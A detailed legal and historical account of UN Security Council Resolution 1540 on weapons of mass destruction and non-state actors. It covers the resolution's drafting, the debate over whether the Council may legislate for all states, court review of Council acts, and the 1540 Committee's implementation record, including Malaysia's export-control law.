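| Subject | Early drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Interdiction | Appeal to "interdict" shipments if necessary | Appeal for cooperative action against illicit trafficking |
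| Disarmament | Not mentioned | Two references in the preamble |
| Existing treaties | References in the preamble | A decision that no duty in the resolution alters members' rights under the three main weapons treaties |
| Follow-up | States report to the Council's president or the Secretary-General; later, a committee for six months | A committee for up to two years |
| Enforcement | No reference to Chapter VII on 16 December | Chapter VII covers every operative paragraph |

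Disarmament mattered to states without nuclear weapons because they had renounced the bomb under the NPT in return for a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers, which are also the Council's permanent members, to work towards disarmament. The first reference to disarmament entered the draft between March and 15 April, by way of a 1992 Council statement. After the debate the sponsors added a sentence encouraging all states to carry out the disarmament treaties they had joined. Datan suspects that the Americans and British had held the subject back to have something to concede. If so, they conceded little, because the references were in the preamble, which creates no duties.

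India and Pakistan won a less prominent concession on treaties. The sponsors made clear that the resolution would not force any state to join a treaty, and they called only on states already party to the weapons treaties to promote them. The European Union would have preferred to call on all states.

The objectors had least success on enforcement. Brazil and Algeria argued that Article 25 made the reference to Chapter VII unnecessary. If the reference had to stay, they proposed confining it to the first three paragraphs, which was close to what the permanent members had written on 19 December. The sponsors refused, saying that Chapter VII made the resolution's binding force plain and showed how seriously the Council took the threat. The phrase "combat by all means" also survived, though it is followed by "in accordance with the Charter of the United Nations".

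The objectors received assurances instead of new wording. Britain said that any enforcement action "would require a new Council decision", the American representative said that the resolution was "not about enforcement", and France and Spain made similar statements. Washington and London had gone to war in Iraq thirteen months earlier on a contested reading of older resolutions, so it was reasonable to doubt a promise outside the text. Still, these assurances carry some legal weight under the Namibia test, and any government that claimed to find authority for force in Resolution 1540 would have to account for its sponsors' statements to the contrary.

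### The binding paragraphs

The Council placed its orders to governments in the first three paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004).

Paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540 bars every state from giving any support to non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things, and from attempting, assisting or financing them. It leaves the method to each state's "national procedures", which partly meets Brazil's request that the Council respect the independence of parliaments.

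Paragraph 3 goes further into daily administration. States must account for and secure weapons-related items in production, use, storage and transport, and protect them physically. They must police their borders against smuggling and illegal brokering, control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, along with the services that support such trade, and penalize violations.

In paragraph 4 the Council set up the committee and called on states to report within six months, by 28 October 2004, on what they had done or meant to do. The United States had resisted any committee until about two weeks before the vote. In the debate, Algeria wanted the committee to have an end date, while Canada and the European Union thought six months too short for useful work. South Korea warned against giving the committee a shorter life than the resolution, but the Council did so. The resolution's duties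 have no end date, but the committee needed a new vote to continue beyond two years, and any permanent member could have vetoed its renewal.

A footnote defines non-state actors as individuals or entities acting without a state's lawful authority in activities the resolution covers. This spared the Council another dispute over the meaning of terrorism. The duties apply whatever the person's cause, so a government need not decide whether someone with nerve gas is a terrorist or a freedom fighter. The definition fits Khan badly, however, since he ran a state laboratory. Datan finds it unclear whether the resolution could have applied to his network, because the people involved had deliberately blurred the lines of authority.

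Paragraph 3 partly closes this gap because it orders controls against proliferation without mentioning non-state actors. It would cover a private company selling centrifuge parts to another government. South Africa complained that the draft ignored proliferation by states, which was true of the first two paragraphs but overstated for the third. The resolution still applied only to future conduct. The American representative said it set a standard for how nations should act, "rather than judging past actions", which must have made it easier for Pakistan to accept.

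### What "appropriate effective" means

The Council used the words "appropriate effective" in paragraph 2 and repeatedly in paragraph 3 but did not define them. On an ordinary reading, "appropriate" lets each state fit its measures to its own legal system, industry and risks, and "effective" means that the measures must work in practice, so an unenforced law would not be enough. A state with no chemical industry may need little more than a criminal law and some border checks, while one with large ports and pharmaceutical factories needs licensing officers and inspectors.

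France defended this freedom in the debate. Its ambassador said the Council would set the goals and leave each state to choose the penalties, regulations and practical measures. Resolution 1373 had given governments similar freedom on asset freezes, though it required those "without delay". Resolution 1540 sets no deadline for its duties. Britain and the United States told states that they did not have to finish their legislation before submitting their first reports.

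The drawback is that hardly anyone can show that a state has broken the rule. When the Council disarmed Iraq, it specified the weapons and the missile range, so an inspector could identify a breach. Under Resolution 1540, a government can claim that its weak controls are appropriate to its circumstances, and the committee, which works by consensus, has no agreed benchmark for disputing that claim. Switzerland singled out this wording as too imprecise. South Africa asked for a list of controlled items because the same materials are found in hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics.

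The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods and the Missile Technology Control Regime had already drawn up such lists. But these are groups of exporting states with limited membership, and Pakistan told the Council that it could not impose their lists on non-members. India made the same point about export controls in general. The critics wanted precision but would not accept the most detailed lists available. The Council settled on a footnote that referred to goods covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or by national lists, without naming any group, and encouraged states to draw up their own lists.

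The main clause of paragraph 3, with its vague demand for "effective measures", was already in the draft of 16 December, when only the permanent members were negotiating, so wider consultation did not cause the vagueness. Consultation also did not make the clause more precise, probably because precise rules would have lost votes.

### The nuclear terrorism convention

While the Council negotiated, the General Assembly already had a draft treaty on part of the same problem. Russia had proposed a convention against nuclear terrorism in the late 1990s, and according to Datan the talks had stalled before September 2001. States disagreed mainly over whether the convention should exclude the armed forces. Many non-aligned governments thought an exclusion would imply that states could lawfully use nuclear weapons.

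The Assembly's negotiators agreed on a text on 1 April 2005, after seven years of work, and the Assembly adopted the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism by consensus on 13 April. The negotiators kept the exclusion but added that the convention does not address whether states may use nuclear weapons. The convention opened for signature in September 2005 and entered into force in July 2007, after twenty-two states had ratified it. Resolution 1540 had bound all 191 UN members on the day the Council adopted it, more than three years before the convention entered into force.

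The convention makes it a crime to possess radioactive material, or to make a device from it, with intent to kill, injure or cause serious damage. It requires members to prosecute or extradite suspects and sets rules for returning seized material. These provisions are more exact than anything in Resolution 1540, and prosecutors can use them. But the convention does not cover chemical or biological weapons, has no system of export controls, and asks states only to make every effort to protect radioactive material, so it could not have replaced the resolution even if the Assembly had finished it in time.

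In 2001 the Council had copied the Financing Convention, but the stalled talks also meant that it had no finished treaty to copy for Resolution 1540. Datan thinks this deprived the resolution of political legitimacy that the earlier one had gained from the treaty. It probably also lengthened the negotiations, since the permanent members had to agree on controls that no general treaty had yet set out.

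Mirzaei Yengejeh, generally a critic of the Council's lawmaking, finds that negotiations on related treaties accelerated after Resolution 1540, although several speakers had feared that the Council would crowd out treaty-making. The Assembly adopted the nuclear terrorism convention in April 2005, and in July states strengthened an older treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material. The Council's vote may have encouraged governments that preferred treaties to show that they could still produce them, but the same terrorist attacks and the same black market drove both efforts, so it is unclear how much the resolution contributed.

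### What the longer talks gained and lost

The five permanent members, which least needed a public hearing, used most of the extra months. The table compares the two legislative resolutions.

| | Resolution 1373 | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted by | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Bush's speech of 23 September 2003 |
| Time to adoption | 17 days | 218 days |
| Permanent members alone | About a day | About five months |
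| Talks including elected members | About a day | About five weeks |
| States heard in public before the vote | None | 51 |
| First reports due | 90 days | Six months |

The wider consultation delayed the vote much less than the talks among the five permanent members did. If the five had agreed as quickly as they did in 2001, the Council could have heard all its critics and still voted within about six weeks of receiving a draft.

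Those five weeks gave the sponsors a public record, a committee with time to work and the votes of sceptics. Pakistan voted yes six days after listing its objections. Its representative again criticised the "restricted consultations" among the five permanent members, but thanked the sponsors for their serious efforts to meet Pakistan's concerns, according to the statement in its UN mission's *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. A resolution that depends on 191 governments writing and enforcing their own laws needs this kind of consent more than a trade embargo does, even though the Charter does not require it.

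The seven-month delay did no visible harm. No terrorist used a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon to cause mass casualties in that time, and Khan's network had collapsed before the vote, though nobody could have known in September 2003 that waiting would be safe. The clearest loss from the text was the appeal for interdiction, which was dropped because of China's position as a permanent member. A shorter public consultation would not have saved it.

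Many states spoke in the debate, but the wider membership had limited influence on the binding text. Sweden asked the Council to guarantee access to national courts for anyone whose rights a state violated while carrying out the resolution. The Council did not include this guarantee. Six years later, British judges struck down asset freezes partly because they lacked one. The main changes Datan traces between the debate and the vote are an added sentence on disarmament, a longer term for the committee and the removal of the phrase "illicit acquisition", which had implied that some states could acquire such weapons lawfully.

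## Whether the Council may make law for all states, 2001–2025

Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540 without withdrawing its objection that the Council had no right to prescribe legislation. Lawyers had been arguing since 2001 about whether legislative resolutions are ultra vires, meaning beyond the Council's powers under the Charter, and no international court has settled the question. The answer matters to governments because in Article 25 they agreed to carry out Council decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". Many lawyers read those words to mean that a decision outside the Charter does not bind anyone.

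Critics of Council legislation argue that Chapter VII is for particular crises and that general rules come from treaties, which bind only the states that join them. They add that because a permanent member can veto any rule it dislikes, five states would be writing law for everyone else. Matthew Happold made the argument about particular crises in a 2003 article on Resolution 1373. Elberling (2005) concludes in *The Ultra Vires Character of Legislative Action by the Security Council* that such legislation exceeds the Council's powers.

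Defenders answer that Article 39 contains no such limit, that states agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, and that some gaps in the law are too dangerous to leave open while governments negotiate. Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, welcomed Resolution 1373 in 2002 as a useful tool if the Council used it prudently. Talmon (2005) gives the most careful defence in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, because he also sets out what the Council may not do.

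### What makes a resolution legislative

Talmon counts a resolution as legislation if it imposes general and abstract duties, written in neutral terms for an indefinite number of cases and usually without a time limit. The order to freeze funds in Resolution 1373 therefore counts, but the nearly identical order in Resolution 1390 (2002) does not, because it targets al-Qaeda and its associates.

In *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator* (2022), Hou claims that nobody had defined a legislative resolution before, and proposes that it must be binding, abstract and general. Talmon had used much the same criteria in 2005. Hou also counts as legislative the resolutions that created the war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, although each dealt with a single conflict and so seems to fail the abstractness criterion.

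By 2005 Talmon had counted four legislative resolutions: 1373, 1540, and two on the International Criminal Court, 1422 and 1487. Lawyers often overlook the two on the Court. They are borderline cases because each ran for only twelve months, but they are a harder test of the Council's powers than 1373 and 1540.

### Resolution 1422 and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, entered into force on 1 July 2002. The United States had not joined and did not want the Court to prosecute Americans serving in UN operations. On 30 June it vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia and made clear that other missions were at risk.

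The Council gave way on 12 July, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1422. Acting under Chapter VII, it asked the Court not to investigate or prosecute, for twelve months, anyone from a state not party to the Rome Statute over acts connected with an operation that the UN had set up or authorised. It also ordered UN members to take no action inconsistent with that request, and said it intended to renew the measure every July for as long as necessary.

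Governments objected on two main grounds. First, the Council had not named a threat to the peace, which Article 39 requires it to do. Second, they thought Article 16 of the Rome Statute, which lets the Council defer an investigation or prosecution for a year at a time, was meant for specific cases, whereas this request covered every future one. Wang lists nineteen states that objected. The six that sat on the Council all voted for the resolution two days after the debate, because the alternative was losing peacekeeping missions.

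The Council renewed the exemption in Resolution 1487 on 12 June 2003 by twelve votes to none, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. In June 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing Iraqi prisoners had appeared and Secretary-General Annan had spoken against another renewal, the United States withdrew its draft because it probably could not find nine votes, and the exemption lapsed. If the exemption had had no end date, like Resolution 1373, the United States could have kept it in force by vetoing any repeal.

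### General dangers as threats to the peace

Happold's objection has little support in the wording of Article 39, which covers "any threat to the peace". Critics infer the limit from the surrounding articles. Article 40 mentions "the parties concerned", and the examples in Article 41, such as cutting trade or diplomatic relations, make sense only against a target. Elberling and Andreas Zimmermann wrote in 2004 that general duties were too different in kind from those examples to fall under Article 41.

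Talmon replies that the list of measures in Article 41 is not exhaustive, as the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held, and that the word "measures" is broad. He adds that the UN's purposes in Article 1 include preventing threats as well as removing them. A body with that task must be able to deal with a danger before it becomes a particular crisis.

His other argument is weaker. He says that if the Council can order states to freeze the funds of everyone who commits one specific terrorist act, it can surely order them to do the same for all such acts. But that reasoning works only from a larger power to a smaller one, so a judge's power to sentence one thief, for example, does not imply a power to write the law on theft.

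Defenders of Council lawmaking find more support in practice. Under treaty law, states' later conduct can count in interpreting a treaty, and the Council had been widening the idea of a threat since the end of the Cold War. In January 1992 its members declared, at a meeting of heads of state and government, that the spread of all weapons of mass destruction was a threat to international peace. Pakistan's claim in 2004 that proliferation was not a threat under Article 39 therefore contradicted a position the Council's members had taken twelve years earlier. The General Assembly had meanwhile described several general problems as threats, including the use of mercenaries. Hurd, in *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law*, observes that lawyers interpret the limits on the Council in light of what it has already done, so each unchallenged step makes the next one easier to defend.

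Judge Percy Spender rejected this kind of reasoning in a 1962 case on UN expenses, writing that "de facto extension of the Charter must be disregarded" (quoted in Tsagourias 2011, *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter*). Yet the International Court of Justice relied on practice in its 1971 ruling on abstentions, so a lawyer who accepts that ruling cannot dismiss practice altogether. The practice in that case, however, was long and nearly unanimous. In 2004, the practice supporting Council legislation consisted of a handful of resolutions, and several states had just protested about the latest.

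The Council has since kept adding counter-terrorism duties with no end date, all by unanimous vote. Resolution 2178 (2014) requires every state to make it a serious crime to travel abroad for terrorism, and Resolution 2396 (2017) requires all states to set up systems for collecting airline passenger data. Wang argues that the Council has largely refrained from legislating over the past decade because it learned from the resistance to Resolution 1540. That may be true of new subjects, but not of terrorism.

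Defenders still have to show that there was a real threat, and the three resolutions differ on this. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 days after an attack that killed thousands. Resolution 1540 dealt with an attack that had not happened, but the Khan network had shown that the means were on sale. In Resolution 1422 the Council identified no threat at all. The Court was eleven days old and had charged nobody, and any danger to peace in Bosnia came from the American veto. The fault of Resolution 1422 was therefore the lack of a threat, not its generality. Talmon notes that the states that criticized it did not dispute the Council's power to lay down abstract and general duties.

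### Consent given in advance

A state can read a treaty before deciding whether to join, and it can avoid some customary rules by objecting while they are forming. Marschik stresses that Council legislation removes both freedoms, along with the legal equality of the states that make a rule. José Alvarez, quoted by Tsagourias, complained in 2003 that such legislation bypasses the multilateral treaty, "the vehicle par excellence of community interest".

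Talmon replies that the Council's decisions also rest on consent, because every member agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry them out. He also answers the objection that the International Court's statute does not list Council resolutions among the sources of law. He says they draw their force from the Charter, which is a treaty, and the statute lists treaties.

States agreed to carry out decisions that the Charter allows, so their consent cannot show that the Charter allows legislation. Anyone who thinks Chapter VII is only for particular crises can say that no state ever consented to anything else. Whether states consented to legislation therefore depends on the argument over Article 39. If the defenders are right about that article, states did consent, though few of them can have expected in 1945 to receive criminal laws this way.

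Consent also matters in practice. When the Council copied the offence from the Financing Convention into Resolution 1373, it left out the accompanying safeguards, including fair treatment for anyone in custody. Governments had agreed to the offence and the safeguards together, and few parliaments had approved either. The Council was more careful in Resolution 1540, which left states' rights under the main weapons treaties unchanged.

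Resolution 1422 was the most contentious, because more than seventy states had already ratified the Rome Statute and many of them thought the Council was rewriting it. Talmon answers that even if Article 16 did not foresee such a request, Charter obligations prevail over other treaties under Article 103. This holds for UN members, but the International Criminal Court is not one. Its judges could have decided for themselves whether the request met the terms of the Statute, but no case ever required them to.

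### Rules made by five states

A permanent member can veto any new rule and any later repeal. Alvarez saw this as a new form of great-power dominance. A powerful state that gets its rules through the Council avoids the bargaining and the limits on its own conduct that a treaty would bring.

The record partly supports him. The United States drafted Resolution 1373, and no other government changed the text. The five permanent members kept disarmament out of the binding part of Resolution 1540. Resolution 1422 protected the citizens of any state outside the Rome Statute, but it was written for the United States. Still, the United States did not always get its way. China got the word "interdict" removed from Resolution 1540, and in 2004 the United States could not get enough votes to renew its exemption.

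Talmon accepts that the Council is neither representative nor democratic but says that this is true of everything it does. He finds it hard to see why an order to suppress terrorist financing should need more democratic backing than a decision to authorise war. This argument is legally sound, since the Charter gives the same fifteen states both powers. It is less effective against the complaint that the Council is undemocratic, because an authorisation of force concerns one conflict, while a legislative resolution affects every country's criminal law, possibly for decades.

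*Legislator of Last Resort*, a 2007 conference paper, concludes that the Council's legitimacy is more secure when it enforces existing law than when it legislates. But it supports legislation on proliferation because the subject is well defined, close to the Council's main task, and suited to rules that apply to all states alike. A general rule treats states more equally than sanctions on a country that a permanent member opposes. Resolution 1373 binds the United States as much as it binds Chad, whereas the Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member.

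### Talmon's limits

If the Council may legislate, the next question is about what. Talmon calls it a single-issue legislature. It may make rules only where there is a genuine link to peace and security, so it can regulate payments connected with terrorism but not banking in general, and it cannot fix the width of states' territorial waters. His other limits are more specific:

- **Weapons held by states.** Under Article 26 the Council draws up plans for regulating armaments and submits them to UN members, who are free to decline. Talmon infers that it cannot forbid all states to develop or possess a type of weapon, cap their military budgets, or abolish their right to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It can disarm a particular state whose conduct makes its weapons a threat, as it did with Iraq.
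- **Treaties.** The Council can take individual duties from a treaty, as it did in 2001, but as a rule it cannot impose a whole one, because a treaty contains technical and administrative clauses that peace does not require.
- **Necessity.** The Council may legislate only when treaties and custom cannot meet the danger. It is always emergency law-making, though the rules need not be temporary.
- **A hearing.** Any member that wants to comment on a draft has a right to do so. Article 31 lets the Council choose which outsiders to invite, but Talmon argues that it has no choice when a measure affects the vital interests of every state.

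These limits would allow Resolution 1540, since its prohibitions concern non-state actors and governments may keep the weapons they lawfully have. Resolution 1373 meets the test of necessity because the Financing Convention was still eighteen ratifications short of entering into force. It hardly meets the test of a hearing, because nobody outside the Council saw the draft in time to ask for one.

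Szasz and the German lawyer Christian Tomuschat disputed the list, as they thought the Council could impose general disarmament too. The condition of necessity is also hard to reconcile with permanent rules. An emergency explains why the Council acted before states could conclude a treaty, but not why its rules should outlast the treaty. Egypt's idea of letting such measures lapse once a treaty was in place would fit Talmon's reasoning better than his own conclusion does. He concedes that necessity restrains the Council little in practice, because the Council itself judges what is necessary and only a plainly disproportionate resolution would break the rule.

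Tsagourias doubts that legal limits can stop the growth of UN powers, since the Charter has no enforceable criteria and no compulsory procedure for settling disputes about them. He proposes the principle of subsidiarity from European Union law, by which a higher authority acts only where lower ones cannot do the job as well. The Council would ask whether states could deal with the threat themselves and, if not, how much to leave to them. Resolution 1540 partly follows this approach by referring to "national procedures". Tsagourias finds the principle in Article 2(7) of the Charter, which keeps the UN out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. This is a weak basis because the same provision exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

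Wang argues that the Council has no legislative power, yet that Resolutions 1373, 1422 and 1540 are binding and not ultra vires. He classes them as cases of *détournement de pouvoir*, a French administrative law term for an official's use of a lawful power for a purpose other than the intended one. French courts annul such acts, which seems to contradict his claim that the resolutions bind. The position makes more sense if misuse leaves an act open to annulment rather than void from the start. The act then binds until a court annuls it, and no court can annul a Council resolution. The practical result is the same as Talmon's, but a government would have a reason in principle to ask for the resolution's repeal.

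### Who can check the Council

Farrall and Halliday note in *Transnational Legal Order through Rule of Law* that the Charter sets out no clear mechanism to temper the Council's power. Simon Chesterman's report on a panel of lawyers and UN officials, held in New York in November 2004, lists other restraints. The Council's own voting rules limit it. The General Assembly can censure it, restrict its budget or ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Judges may examine a resolution when a case depends on it, and states can refuse to comply. The Assembly has never asked the Court about a legislative resolution, so the main evidence comes from three sets of judgments, none of which concerned such a resolution.

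In the Lockerbie case the International Court of Justice put a Council decision ahead of a treaty, but only provisionally. Three days after the hearings ended on 28 March 1992, the Council adopted Resolution 748, which ordered Libya to surrender the two suspects or face sanctions. On 14 April the Court refused Libya interim protection by eleven votes to five, and said it was not yet deciding the resolution's final legal effect. In 1998 it ruled that it could hear the case, but left the resolution's effect for the last stage. Libya and its opponents dropped the case in 2003, so the Court never decided that effect.

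The judges disagreed about how far they could review the Council's actions. Stephen Schwebel, dissenting in 1998, denied that the Court had any power of judicial review over the Council. The majority in the 1971 Namibia opinion had also disclaimed such a power, but it then considered the objections to the Council's resolutions and described South Africa's presence in Namibia as "validly declared illegal". Talmon takes that phrase as a sign that the Court had, at least implicitly, examined the Council's action.

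Dusko Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes in prison camps, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal trying him. In October 1995 the tribunal's appeal judges agreed to consider this, because the tribunal could not try anyone if it was unlawful. They held that the Charter did not leave the Council "legibus solutus", or unbound by law, but found that the Council had acted lawfully. The judgment can be used to argue both for and against the Council's power to make law for all states. The judges called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" and gave the Council wide discretion, but they also observed that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense. Two years later, a trial chamber of the Rwanda tribunal said that the Council's assessment of a threat was "not justiciable", meaning that no court could review it.

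European judges had the most effect. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had his European assets frozen from October 2001 because a Council committee had put him on its al-Qaeda list. In 2005 the European Union's lower court held that it could test the underlying resolutions only against the few norms of international law that no state may set aside, and it dismissed his claim. In September 2008 the higher court, the European Court of Justice, reviewed only the European regulation that carried out the listing, not the Council's resolution. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, because he had never been told the evidence against him, and gave the EU three months to correct this. The EU listed him again, and the courts again ruled for him, with the final judgment in July 2013.

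In response, the Council created an ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests for removal from people on the list. In 2011 it decided that her recommendation to remove a name would take effect after sixty days unless the whole committee agreed otherwise or a member referred the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012.

Courts can review sanctions more easily under legislative resolutions than under the Council's own lists. Because states choose whom to sanction under Resolution 1373, a judge can strike down a listing without contradicting the Council. The EU's lower court did so in December 2006 for an Iranian opposition group, a year after it rejected a challenge by Kadi, whom the Council itself had listed. In the Ahmed case of 2010, British judges were likewise able to strike down the Treasury's order. The abstract wording that troubles critics of the Council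 thus lets individuals appeal, but the appeal is against their own government and works only where the courts are independent.

### Legitimacy and obedience

A measure is legal if the Council had the power to adopt it, but it has legitimacy only if states accept that the Council used this power properly. Many lawyers expect a lack of legitimacy to reduce compliance, because the Council relies on states to carry out its orders. Chesterman's report concludes that states will obey the rules only if they take part in making them. It gives no data, and the evidence is mixed.

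The clearest case of states disobeying the Council on grounds of fairness concerns the sanctions on Libya. In June 1998 the African heads of state decided that their countries would stop applying the sanctions from September unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August the two governments offered a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law, and the Council endorsed the plan. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions. The threat worked because dozens of states made it together and many of them sympathised with Libya.

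Governments have resisted Resolution 1373 far less, although it was the least consultative of the legislative resolutions. Talmon quotes Greenstock as saying that members had not come to his committee with complaints about the Council, "which they might well have had". The late reports were probably due more to a lack of officials than to protest.

Wang cites research by Martin Binder and Monika Heupel, who coded what governments said about the Council as a whole in General Assembly debates and found far more criticism than praise, much of it about procedure. Their research measures opinion, but a government can criticize the Council in a speech and still freeze assets as the Council requires.

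The states that protested in 2004 are a more direct test of whether doubts about legitimacy determined compliance. India and Pakistan had legal objections to Resolution 1540, but neither was among the slowest to carry it out. Pakistan passed a new export control law in September 2004, and India passed an act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction in June 2005. Both also had other reasons to act. Pakistan wanted to repair its reputation after the Khan affair, and India wanted nuclear cooperation from Washington.

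## Carrying out Resolution 1540, 2004–2026

The governments slowest to carry out Resolution 1540 mostly had few officials and little weapons-related industry, unlike India and Pakistan. To get them to comply, the Security Council relied on the 1540 Committee, which can ask questions and arrange help but cannot punish anyone.

### Reports, matrices and requests for help

States' first reports were due on 28 October 2004, and most governments missed the deadline. In April 2006, 62 of the 191 UN members had still not submitted one. The later counts in the table come from the 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) and from Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by a research organisation that follows the Council's work.

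| Date | Members that had never reported |
|---|---|
| April 2006 | 62 |
| April 2011 | 25 |
| April 2016 | 17 |
| March 2026 | 8 |

Eight UN members had still not reported under Resolution 1540 almost twenty-two years after its adoption, whereas every member had reported under Resolution 1373 within twenty-one months. By April 2016, 176 states had reported under Resolution 1540, but 63 of them had never sent a second report, and more than three-quarters of all the reports dated from 2004 to 2008.

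States' reports vary widely in detail, so the committee's experts record their findings for each state in a standard table called a matrix. The 2016 version had 332 fields covering the duties in paragraphs 2 and 3 of the resolution. One field might record a law against making biological weapons, and another the penalty for breaking it. The experts increasingly fill the fields from published laws and other official documents because few states send new reports. A working group of the committee checks the draft, the state can comment, and the committee then approves and publishes the matrix.

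The committee also encourages states to write voluntary action plans, which set out the laws and training they still need. By April 2016, 25 states had submitted one, and *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, an American research institute, later counted 47. States can also ask the committee for help with legal drafting, training or equipment. The committee passes these requests to governments and organisations that might fund or carry out the work, a process it calls "matchmaking". It does not finance the projects, though a trust fund managed by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) pays for workshops and training. Requests can therefore wait a long time for a donor. In 2016 the committee admitted that it needed to respond better to requests that depended on dedicated funding.

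### Less than half of the possible measures

For the 2016 review, the committee added up the matrices of all 193 members and found 30,632 of 64,076 possible measures, or 48 per cent. The share was 51 per cent for nuclear weapons, 50 per cent for chemical weapons and 42 per cent for biological weapons. It varied much more by region than by weapon type, from 85 per cent in Western states and 80 in Eastern Europe to 41 in Asia and the Pacific, 39 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 28 in Africa.

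States had done far better on paragraph 2, which requires them to ban non-state actors from having anything to do with these weapons, than on paragraph 3, which requires them to secure materials, police borders and control exports. The committee recorded 66 per cent of the possible measures under paragraph 2, and subtracting those from the total leaves 42 per cent under paragraph 3. Paragraph 2 is easier to carry out because a parliament can ban private nerve gas with one clause in the penal code, whereas export control needs a list of goods, an office that issues licences and customs officers who can recognise a listed valve or pump.

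The next table gives some of the committee's figures on paragraph 2. In each pair, the first number is how many of the 193 members had a law, and the second is how many had penalties or other means of enforcing one.

| Prohibited to non-state actors | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | 146 / 117 | 161 / 142 | 129 / 105 |
| Possession | 135 / 122 | 151 / 141 | 116 / 103 |
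| Transport | 110 / 104 | 106 / 106 | 97 / 95 |
| Use | 151 / 139 | 175 / 159 | 152 / 135 |
| Financing | 158 / 155 | 166 / 161 | 161 / 156 |
| Means of delivery | 41 / 37 | 116 / 93 | 105 / 68 |

The committee wrote that the total number of measures had grown by about 7 per cent since 2011, and Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) repeated the figure. This understates the change, because the rise was 7 percentage points. The average state had 93 measures in 2008, 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016, an increase of nearly a fifth since 2011. Even so, at seven points every five years, the average state would not fill its matrix until the 2050s.

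Some of the growth also came from better research. The committee acknowledged that some new entries were laws from before 2010 that the experts had missed, and that a few older entries had disappeared from the revised matrices.

The next full review was due before the committee's mandate ended in April 2021. The pandemic delayed it, and the Council twice extended the mandate by less than a year to give the committee time to finish, which it did in November 2022. The committee had planned a matrix with fewer fields after 2016, so percentages from later years may not be comparable with the earlier ones. After the review, the Council kept the existing system in Resolution 2663 and extended the mandate of the committee and its experts to 30 November 2032 (Security Council Report's *S/RES/2663*). It also asked for another full review by December 2027.

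That was the latest of several renewals. The Council had extended the committee's original two-year mandate by two years in 2006, three in 2008 and ten in 2011. No permanent member vetoed any of these renewals, including the one in 2022, which passed nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### What a full matrix would not prove

The "enforcement" column of the matrix lists penalties and other provisions for enforcing the law, but not how often officials inspect laboratories, refuse licences or prosecute smugglers. A government that passes a strict law and never applies it therefore fills both columns. UNODA's newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that Asian trade officials made a similar point at a forum in Manila in March 2026. In their view, licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge a system by, and it mattered equally how early the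 system identified risks and how well institutions followed their own procedures.

The matrix also applies the same 332 fields to every state, whatever its industry, so a country with no nuclear material loses points for having no rules on how to store it. The resolution asks only for "appropriate" measures, so a low score need not mean a breach, and Africa's 28 per cent probably exaggerates the gap in its laws. The score still has some value. The committee pointed out that smugglers can exploit a lack of port controls to route goods through a country that makes nothing dangerous.

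Private companies carry out some of the controls. In March 2026 the delivery company DHL told UNODA and the committee's experts that it checks shipments, customers and suppliers in more than 220 countries and territories against UN, American and European sanctions lists. These checks may catch a suspect customer in a country with a nearly empty matrix, but they cannot replace a licensing office that can decide whether an unlisted buyer should have a particular machine.

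The 1540 Committee does not use the matrix to judge states' compliance. Its *1540 Matrices* includes a disclaimer that the tables do not prejudge any discussion of a state's compliance elsewhere in the UN. This caution makes governments more willing to supply information, but it also means that, after more than twenty years, no UN body has an official list of compliant states.

### How Malaysia built a control system

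Malaysia had a particular reason to act on Resolution 1540, because the centrifuge parts found on the BBC China in 2003 came from a factory near Kuala Lumpur. The factory's owners said they had not known what the parts were for, and the police cleared them. Malaysia had a customs law and a 1984 act on atomic energy, but no general law controlling the export of goods that could help make weapons. The government detained B. S. A. Tahir, the network's middleman in Malaysia, under a security law that allowed detention without trial, and released him in 2008.

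The resolution required Malaysia to close this gap from April 2004, but Parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act only in April 2010, days before Prime Minister Najib Razak travelled to Washington for President Barack Obama's summit on nuclear security. The act covers exports, transit, trans-shipment and brokering, all of which paragraph 3 of the resolution mentions. Malaysia adapted the European Union's list of controlled goods, which saved it years of technical work. Licensing started in 2011. A new office in the trade ministry handled permits, except those for nuclear materials, communications equipment and medicines, which went to specialised agencies.

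The act also has a "catch-all" clause, which lets officials control unlisted goods that might contribute to a weapons programme or other restricted activity. In July 2025 the Malaysian government used this clause to require permits for exports and trans-shipments of advanced American AI chips, with thirty days' notice. Officials could extend controls to the chips without going back to parliament.

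The timing suggests that American pressure and Malaysia's interest in trade with the United States mattered more than the legal duty, which had not changed since 2004. The duty still helped, because it set out for the drafters what a law should cover and allowed ministers to present the act as an obligation to the UN rather than a favour to Washington.

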